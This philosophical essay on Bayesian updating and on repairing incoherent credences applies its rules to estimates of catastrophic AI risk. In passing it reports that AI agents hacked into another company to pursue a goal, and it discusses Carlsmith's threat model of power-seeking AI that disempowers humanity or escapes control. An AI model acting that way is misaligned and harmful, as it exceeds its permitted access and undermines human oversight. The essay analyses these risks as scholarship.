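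Christensen concludes that stored learning is valuable because it is learning, no matter who did it. He proposes a principle of Epistemic Impartiality, under which the standards for which beliefs a person could rationally adopt should not give any of her present opinions special status merely because they are hers. A rule that values agreement with her past self breaks this principle because it selects opinions by who held them. Christensen compares such a rule to one that gives a belief credit for being pleasant.

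Impartial people would still have fairly stable beliefs, because they usually have good reason to think their own opinions reliable and often have no one else's to consult. Richard Foley argued that a person has to settle any conflict from her current perspective, so her current opinion takes priority over one she expects to hold later. Christensen replies that relying on one's own beliefs when there are no others to use is different from preferring them to equally good alternatives. A person can defer, from her current perspective, to someone she knows will contradict her.

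### Accuracy, judged by one's own credences

Conditionalization can also be defended without appealing to stability. Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, it is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good credences are as a guide to the truth.

The forecaster's case shows how this works. Suppose her credence in C given A is 0.10, and she is deciding what credence x she should have in C if she learns A. By her present credences, her expected inaccuracy after learning A, again measured by the squared difference from the truth value, is

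0.9x² + 0.1(1 − x)².

This is smallest when x is 0.10, the value that conditionalization requires. For the forecaster whose credence in C given A is 0.30, the formula is 0.7x² + 0.3(1 − x)², which is smallest when x is 0.30.

| Credence in C after learning A | Expected inaccuracy if C given A is 0.10 | Expected inaccuracy if C given A is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.092 | 0.268 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
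| 0.30 | 0.130 | 0.210 |

Both forecasters expect to lose accuracy if they leave P(C) at 0.06, so the argument does not support keeping an existing opinion unchanged. But each also expects her own figure to be more accurate than the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* says that conditionalizing does best "by the lights of the agent's original credence function". The theorem therefore answers the objection about stability but not the one about arbitrary starting points.

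Briggs and Pettigrew (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, argue that if someone's plan violates conditionalization, some other combination of starting credences and plan is certain to be more accurate overall. Their argument does not judge a rule by the person's own credences. It would rule out having a credence of 0.10 in C given A while planning to have a credence of 0.06 in C after learning A. It would not rule out either forecaster's credences, as long as she planned to conditionalize.

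The case for Jeffrey's rule, which covers uncertain evidence, is weaker. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that the rule conflicts with the demand for accuracy unless one assumes that conditional credences stay fixed, which is a kind of stability. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the betting argument for conditionalization works only if the propositions a person might learn exclude one another. Otherwise, a bookmaker can exploit people who conditionalize.

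Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, explains why the accuracy theorem does not forbid using Christensen's downloader, even though doing so replaces one's credences without conditionalizing. In Carr's example, a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and if biased it lands heads three quarters of the time. You learn that the coin landed heads, while a colleague who started with the same credences learns whether it is fair. You can swap your credences for hers, but you would lose your knowledge of how the coin landed.

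We can measure inaccuracy by summing the squared errors over the four possible outcomes (a fair or biased coin, landing heads or tails). After seeing heads, your expected inaccuracy is 0.48 if you keep your credences and 0.275 if you adopt your colleague's, so you should expect to gain from the swap. If you had seen tails, the figures would have been about 0.44 and 0.71, and you should have refused. Tails is good evidence that the coin is fair, so you would already have known a good deal about both the coin's bias and how it landed.

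The theorem compares only rules that fix in advance which credences follow each piece of evidence. When you take your colleague's credences, you don't know in advance what they will be. Carr offers two responses. One could keep conditionalization and deny that taking them is epistemically rational, even if it is useful. Or one could adopt a more liberal rule, that an ideally rational person's credences change only to maximize their expected accuracy. Under the liberal rule, agreement with one's past self has no independent value, as Christensen argued.

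### Using only present evidence

Some philosophers go further and hold that what a person should believe depends only on her present state of mind, a view called time-slice epistemology. Cassell's *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* examines two replacements for conditionalization, one that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 and one that Brian Hedden proposed in 2015.

One motive for the view is that people may have no access to their earlier credences. Another comes from puzzles about personal identity. Hedden imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her body, and creates an exact duplicate in each of two other cities. It seems that we can work out what each duplicate should believe without settling whether either is the same person as the original, but conditionalization applies to a duplicate only if she is the same person.

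Hedden's rule assumes that there is a single rational credence function, p, that everyone should start from. Under the rule, a person's credence in H should always be p(H|E), where E is all her current evidence. As long as she loses no evidence, this gives the same results as conditionalization starting from p. The rule excludes arbitrary starting points only by assuming that a unique correct one exists. To use it, the forecaster would have to know p(C|A), which is exactly what she and the other forecaster disagree about.

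Meacham's rule has a person average the recommendations of all the credence functions she might previously have had, giving each a weight equal to her present credence that it was hers. Suppose the forecaster learns A and is 80% confident that her earlier credence in C given A was 0.10, and 20% confident that it was 0.30. Her new credence in C should be

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14.

If an agent knows what her earlier credences were, the rule agrees with conditionalization. Like conditionalization, it therefore makes her new credences depend on an arbitrary starting point, through her beliefs about what that starting point was. Christensen could also ask why she should average only credences that might have been her own.

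Cassell objects to Hedden that a person's total evidence can contradict itself. Suppose it seems to the forecaster in the morning that an AI system failed a safety test. In the afternoon it seems to her that the system passed, but she still remembers her morning impression. If both impressions supply evidence, she has to condition on a contradiction, which is impossible. She could ignore her memory whenever it causes a conflict, but Cassell considers this ad hoc, because the later impression might be the mistaken one. Counting only true propositions as evidence would solve the problem, but Hedden wanted a rule that would work with any account of evidence. The objection matters less to someone who already accepts that evidence must be true.

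Meacham's rule gives no guidance to people who have no opinion about their earlier credences, and Cassell thinks such cases are common. The rule also departs from conditionalization when a person is certain about her earlier credences but wrong. Cassell doubts that it is similar enough to conditionalization to count as a replacement, because it uses present beliefs about earlier credences instead of the credences themselves. Cassell's own proposal combines features of both rules and has people judge how much weight their remembered evidence deserves.

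### Keeping what one has learned

Carr defends rules that apply over time. In one of her examples, a man has strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime. He reads a study that counts against them, forgets it completely, and goes on as confidently as before. If only his present state matters, he has done nothing wrong. In another, a woman's beliefs change at random every minute. She would say she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph, though at each moment her beliefs fit together perfectly.

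Carr thinks that both people fall short of an epistemic ideal, even if neither could help it. She treats forgetting as a similar limitation, like people's inability to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. These are good reasons to want rules that connect one time with another. But the fault in both examples is that somebody loses information, and one can regret that without valuing agreement with oneself. Carr also distinguishes conditionalization from conservatism, which may let people keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it. Conditionalization requires them to remember the evidence as well.

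Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should sometimes keep beliefs that their present evidence no longer supports. Suppose that on Monday you start building an exact duplicate of your brain, to be kept alive in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. It has the same experiences and apparent memories as you do. If your evidence consists of these, it no longer favours your being the original, and your credence that you are an ordinary person should apparently fall to about one half. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you knew on Monday what would happen and never thought that switching on a duplicate would give you a reason to doubt who you were.

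He adds three more arguments against becoming unsure. Your beliefs would predictably become less accurate, since you would no longer be confident where you were born or went to school. You would also lose money, because on Monday you would pay $0.90 for a bet that returns $1 if you once went to school, and after the duplication you would sell it for $0.60. Finally, you could manipulate your own beliefs. If you were worried about a lump in your neck, you could have someone build 100 duplicates of you with harmless lumps, and then become confident that yours was harmless too.

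Arguably, your evidence does differ from the duplicate's, because your memories of Monday are genuine and the duplicate's are not. Schwarz therefore gives a case in which this makes no difference. While you and your friend Pedro are asleep, somebody tosses a coin that has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies, and if it lands tails, the machine splits you into 99 copies. Either way, 100 people wake up in 100 identical rooms. You wake up and notice that you are not Pedro.

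Before the experiment, your credence in heads was 0.99. One in 100 of the people waking up is not a Pedro if the coin landed heads, compared with 99 in 100 if it landed tails. If you now consider only your present evidence, heads and tails come out equally likely, since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, and your credence in heads falls to 0.5. Schwarz thinks it should stay at 0.99, because you have learned nothing unexpected and lost no evidence.

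Schwarz also answers Christensen directly. He understands conditionalization as a rule for how a state of mind should change, and the old credences matter because they are where the change begins. If you see someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out, you should think that one is left, and you need what you learned first to work that out. It would be fair to ask what was special about the old credences if the rule instead told people to look them up and choose them over other people's.

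This explains why the earlier state matters, but it gives no reason to refuse an equally reliable replacement. Schwarz suggests that his principle may need an exception for chances to improve one's beliefs without relevant new evidence, citing Christensen's paper. He and Christensen probably disagree about the brain in the vat, because Christensen bases every reason for keeping a belief on the person's present grounds for thinking it accurate. Even in that case, Schwarz is defending beliefs that good evidence once supported, so a belief about an unborn child formed on a whim would not qualify. He concedes that most of his cases are far-fetched and may have little practical relevance.

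### Credit for holding an incoherent credence

The forecaster's original credences were P(A) = 0.6, P(C|A) = 0.3 and P(C) = 0.06, which are incoherent. A person who starts with coherent credences and conditionalizes correctly always ends with coherent ones, so her three numbers cannot all accurately reflect what she has learned. She has guessed, miscalculated or forgotten something. The *ceteris paribus* defence does little to help her, because she knows that at least one of the three is defective, though not which.

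As with plain beliefs, giving the three credences equal credit for being held does not show which one to revise if nothing else distinguishes them. But suppose her weights already vary with the evidence, as they did when she judged P(C) less reliable than the other two and the weights on P(A), P(C|A) and P(C) were 4, 4 and 1. If a conservative then adds a fixed credit to each weight because she holds all three credences, the equal credit does affect the answer.

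| Credit added to each weight | Resulting weights | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 3 | 0.456 | 0.228 | 0.104 |
| 8 | 12, 12, 9 | 0.432 | 0.216 | 0.093 |
| Without limit | Nearly equal | 0.416 | 0.208 | 0.087 |

The larger the credit, the less the differences in reliability matter. Conservatism therefore dilutes the evidence. If the forecaster's estimates of her own errors are right, weights of 4, 4 and 1 already make the best use of her three numbers, and any added credit will make the result less accurate on average.

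Christensen's principle suggests a way to check whether her weights reflect attachment to her own opinions. She can imagine that a colleague gave her the same three numbers and had arrived at each exactly as she did. If she would repair the colleague's numbers differently from her own, she is favouring some of hers because they are hers. Weights based on reliability would lead her to repair both sets in the same way.

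The strongest defence of conservatism is Harman's point that people forget most of their evidence. The forecaster may have settled on 0.06 after weeks of careful reading and now remember only the number. If she gave P(C) a low weight because she could no longer cite an argument for it, she may have given up the best-supported of her three opinions. Raising its weight from 1 to 4 to allow for this would lower the repaired P(C) from 0.125 to 0.087.

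That is a good reason to be careful, but the number should get extra weight because it is a trace of old evidence, and a colleague's number with the same history should get just as much. Any of her three credences might also preserve something she has forgotten. This possibility favours P(C) only if she has some reason to think P(C) is more likely than the others to do so, such as vaguely remembering the reading or knowing that she made up P(A) yesterday.

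Her general reliability could supply such a reason, as it did for Feldman's belief about the governor of New York. But people can check their beliefs about politicians and learn how often they are right. The forecaster has no comparable record for catastrophes that nobody has yet seen, so the fact that she already assigns a probability of 0.06 should count for less.

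## Applying the rules to AI risk credences, 2021 to 2026

The laws of probability apply to one person's credences at one time, not to a list of survey medians, each of which is the middle answer to a single question. The table shows three imaginary people who all multiply their probabilities correctly. As before, A is the arrival this century of AI that outperforms people at nearly all work, and C is a catastrophe caused by such AI.

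| | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Second person | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Third person | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The medians are the same three incoherent numbers as the forecaster's, even though each person in the table has coherent credences. The averages are also incoherent, because the average P(C) is 0.18 but the averages of the other two columns multiply to 0.16.

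Before applying any rule to a set of AI risk credences, one has to check that the same person gave all of them and that they concern the same events. Much of the published evidence fails at least one of these checks.

### Survey questions that different people answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* explains that most questions go to a random part of the sample so that the project can ask more questions. In the October 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a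 50% chance by 2116.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, confirms that the two questions went to different participants. Because AI Impacts chose them at random, the two groups should have held similar opinions. The gap is therefore good evidence that many researchers would have answered differently if they had received the other question. It does not show that any of them held both opinions, which would seem contradictory, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

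The questions may also concern different events. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* quotes the survey team as saying they do not know what explains the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, which may have led respondents to think of more obstacles. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from some jobs. The word "automatable" counts against that explanation because it refers to what machines could do, though some respondents may have read the word differently.

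One could treat the two questions as imperfect measurements of a single opinion, as Lindley and colleagues would. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools them and gets a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a sensible summary if the questions mean the same thing, but if respondents saw a real difference between tasks and jobs, the pooled dates don't describe their views on either.

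The survey also used three wordings for the risk of extinction. In 2023, about half of the respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About a quarter answered the same question with a 100-year limit, and the rest estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. Any outcome that fits one of the two narrower wordings also fits the general one, so the general outcome must be at least as probable. Yet *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% for the general wording and 10% for one of the narrower ones.

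Again, different people answered. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because respondents favour round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Comments on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* point out that the 100-year limit could explain some differences between the answers. But a time limit can only lower the answer to the question that includes it, so it could not explain a higher number for a narrower question.

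Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered one of the three wordings and a related question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who gave 20% to extinction or disempowerment and 5% to an extremely bad outcome would seem inconsistent, but she might be coherent if she thought, as one commenter suggested, that severe disempowerment could be good. Counting the people who answered this way would require comparing each respondent's two answers, because medians do not contain that information.

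AI Impacts published its most recent results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, though the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), that the 50% date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, so the gap had narrowed from 69 years to 56. The median for the general extinction question had risen from 5% to 10%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Opinions differ so much that the median is of very little use in deciding what any one researcher should revise.

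### One person's estimate in six steps

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk in a report he wrote in 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position, and asked how likely they were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He split the question into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

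| Claim about the years to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Value that would raise the total to 10% by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 0.65 | None |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | None |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 0.65 | None |
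| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | None |

The six numbers multiply to about 0.051, which Carlsmith reported as roughly 5%. He calculated the total from the steps, so it could not conflict with them. But he did not treat the total as firm. When he tried low and high values for the steps, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

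A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, as *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* notes. This change doesn't mean his earlier credences were incoherent, and the new total doesn't show which steps he changed. But if someone adopted a total of exactly 10% while keeping all six original probabilities, her credences would be incoherent, because the steps would still imply 5.1%.

If she measures a change by the number of beliefs it revises, she has three equally small repairs. She can lower the total to 5.1%, or raise either the third or the fifth step to 0.78. Changing only one of the other four steps wouldn't be enough, because its probability would have to exceed 1. The same limit complicates the entrenchment rule. If the claim about incentives is her least entrenched, raising it to certainty brings the total only to 6.4%, so she has to revise something else as well.

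With unweighted distance, her answer depends heavily on the scale she uses. If she minimizes the squared changes in her seven probabilities, nearly all the change falls on the total, which ends at about 5.4%. If she minimizes the squared changes in their logarithms, the total ends at about 9%. A cut of five percentage points in the total is small in absolute terms but large in proportion, and on the logarithmic scale she can spread an increase across the six steps instead. With weights, she could reach almost any total in between.

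On the logarithmic scale, then, the headline number changes less when she divides the argument behind it into more steps. With equal weights, the headline takes a third of the change when there are two steps and about a seventh when there are six. The smaller share is reasonable if every step is a separate guess with its own error, since errors build up along a chain, but not if she has only split one guess into more pieces.

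Carlsmith faced a related worry, that a long chain of steps can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that there were questions about this but replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. A version with three premises also gave about 5%. Dividing the question in different ways is a better check than repeating the multiplication, because a person who gets different totals has found an inconsistency in their credences.

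Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, later gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, which implied an overall probability of only 1%. In supplementary questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. Even a single superforecaster could consistently hold both estimates, because the 2.4% has a deadline 130 years later than the 1%.

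### Headlines that cannot be checked

Many published estimates of AI risk don't include probabilities for the steps leading to the outcome. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That figure can't be incoherent on its own, so testing it for coherence would require his credences about the steps. The newspaper's summary of the article gives the period as "this decade", which is shorter, so comparing the summary's figure with a ten-year estimate would mean comparing probabilities of different events.

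A more serious mix-up affected the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events. Their average answer was 23%. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario and was later corrected. An expert can expect 23% of the panel to choose a scenario while giving it a very different probability herself.

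The institute's other work is a more promising place to look for incoherence in one person's beliefs. Its report on conditional trees includes questions about AI. Conditional questions ask how likely a catastrophe is if some earlier event happens. When a forecaster also gives the probability of that event and the overall probability of the catastrophe, anyone can check whether her numbers are consistent.

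None of the figures above shows one person holding incoherent credences about the same AI risk at the same time, so the test case is still the invented example of the forecaster's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.06.

### Four grounds for protecting a credence

If she counts changes, her three single repairs tie. If she uses unweighted distance, P(C) comes out at about 0.145 when she minimizes the squared changes in her credences, and about 0.087 when she minimizes the squared changes in their logarithms. To use entrenchment or weighted distance, she has to decide which number to protect, and she could do so on at least four grounds.

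The first is explanatory role, which Gärdenfors had in mind. The steps of an argument explain why a catastrophe might happen, whereas the figure of 0.06 explains nothing. This suggests keeping P(A) and P(C|A) and raising P(C) to 0.18. But a general account may also support a low headline figure, such as that societies notice dangerous technologies and correct them before the damage is irreversible. In a comment published by the blog Astral Codex Ten, a participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks recalled an extreme case, a group member who thought that no existential catastrophe could happen unless God decided to end the world. Someone with that belief would have to reject any steps that implied a high risk. As with plain beliefs, the forecaster first has to decide which account is true.

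She could instead protect the number with the most direct evidence. That favours P(A), because people can measure AI progress and soon check their predictions. In spring 2026, the institute asked when AI would complete longer software tasks with 80% success. When the survey began, AI could complete tasks that take people about 1.5 hours at that success rate, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This evidence is only partly direct, because A covers nearly all work, not just software.

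Evidence for P(C|A) is harder to get before such AI exists. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims about timelines, misaligned goals, power-seeking and disempowerment, so a reader can weigh the evidence for each. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. That is direct evidence that AI agents will do harmful things in pursuit of a goal, but only indirect evidence that people would permanently lose control. Because evidence for it is harder to get, P(C|A) is a natural candidate for revision, and lowering it alone takes it to 0.10.

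A forecaster who relies on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, might instead protect her low P(C), because no technology has yet caused human extinction. If she also thinks that most predicted technological revolutions fail to arrive on time, she will lower P(A) to 0.20. But it is hard to choose what counts as similar. Machines can now do many tasks that people once thought beyond them, which supports a high P(A), and a pessimist could compare AI to a more capable species displacing a less capable one. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to record an extinction.

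The last ground is how many other credences depend on a given credence, which is close to Harman's idea of strength of belief. The forecaster's expectations about jobs, economic growth and electricity demand may all depend on P(A), while little depends on P(C). She would then keep P(A) and raise P(C) to 0.18. But if she derived those expectations from P(A), they are no evidence for it, and they will be wrong if it is wrong. They support it only if she had independent reasons for them, such as figures on investment in computer chips.

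| Ground | Number most naturally protected | Number most naturally revised | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory role | P(C given A) | P(C) | P(C) rises to 0.18 |
| Directness of evidence | P(A) | P(C given A) | P(C given A) falls to 0.10 |
| Base rates | P(C) | P(A) | P(A) falls to 0.20 |
| Other credences that depend on it | P(A) | P(C) | P(C) rises to 0.18 |

Each row is one plausible reading, and someone with different background beliefs could fill in the table differently. But some of the four grounds are better than others. A weight should measure how far wrong a number is likely to be. Directness and base rates bear on that, but explanatory role does so only when there is reason to believe the explanation. Dependence mainly measures how much trouble a revision would cause, which is a reason to be careful before revising a credence but not a reason to think it accurate.

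The way a question is asked may also affect how reliable the answer is. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Asked to state risks as "1 in X", they gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than other respondents did. AI Impacts thinks it premature to rely on a single result this extreme, and notes that people who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who have not. But if the effect is real, a forecaster should be as wary of a very small P(C) that she stated directly as of a larger one that she would abandon after seeing such examples.

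### How two forecasters can keep their headlines

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. According to the institute's full report, they disagreed strongly about the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a disagreement is not incoherent, but it can persist even when both sides find mistakes in their own numbers, because each side is free to choose its grounds for treating some beliefs as more entrenched than others.

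Suppose a worried and an unworried forecaster both put P(A) at 0.6 and P(C|A) at 0.3, which imply a P(C) of 0.18. The worried forecaster directly estimates P(C) at 0.40 and the unworried one at 0.06, so both are incoherent. The unworried forecaster cites the fact that no technology has yet caused such a catastrophe. She ranks P(C) and P(A) above P(C|A), and lowers P(C|A) to 0.10. The worried forecaster thinks his estimate of P(C) is supported by a general theory that less capable agents lose control to more capable ones. He thinks his 0.3 was a hasty guess, so he raises P(C|A) to 0.67.

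Each forecaster is now coherent after changing only the number they ranked lowest, and both headlines are unchanged. The two used to agree about how dangerous such AI would be, but their estimates of that danger now differ by a factor of nearly seven. An observer who saw only the rankings could not tell whether either forecaster had chosen a ranking to protect a headline. Critics of entrenchment complain about this circularity.

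### The case for declaring priorities first

The rules constrain the forecasters more if they state their priorities before seeing what those priorities imply. Suppose that, before multiplying, both agree that a directly stated P(C) is the least reliable of the three numbers, and adopt the earlier weights of 4, 4 and 1 on the logarithmic scale. The unworried forecaster's P(C) then rises to 0.125, as before, and the worried forecaster's falls from 0.40 to about 0.235. The gap between their values of P(C) shrinks from a factor of 6.7 to a factor of 1.9.

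They do not have to agree on the weights. If one of them trusts headlines more, declaring it shows others where they disagree and lets them ask for the evidence. But a declaration is easy to fake when a person can do the multiplication in her head. It would be more convincing if she had chosen her weights while working on another subject, or if a colleague chose them after hearing how she arrived at each number but not the numbers.

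The forecasting company FutureSearch also reports that AI agents whose forecasts are more consistent with one another are more accurate. It argues that a consistent but wrong set of forecasts must describe a coherent world other than ours, and that such a set is hard to produce when each forecast has to be defensible by itself. This supports checking for incoherence, but it does not show that repairing incoherent forecasts makes them accurate, since knowing more may make an agent both consistent and accurate. On AI catastrophe, the worried and unworried forecasters each produced a coherent set with a single change, and nobody can yet check their headline forecasts against events.

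A forecaster can test her priorities on other risks in the meantime. Suppose the unworried forecaster also puts the chance that an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory this century at 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe if one does at 0.2, and the overall chance of such a catastrophe at 0.02. The first two numbers imply 0.10. If she raises the overall chance to 0.10, she has kept her estimates for the steps and given up her overall estimate, the opposite of what she did for AI. She may have a good reason, such as the fact that laboratory accidents, unlike AI of this kind, have a track record. But she now has to state that reason, and she must be willing to accept it even if it raises her estimate of the risk from AI.
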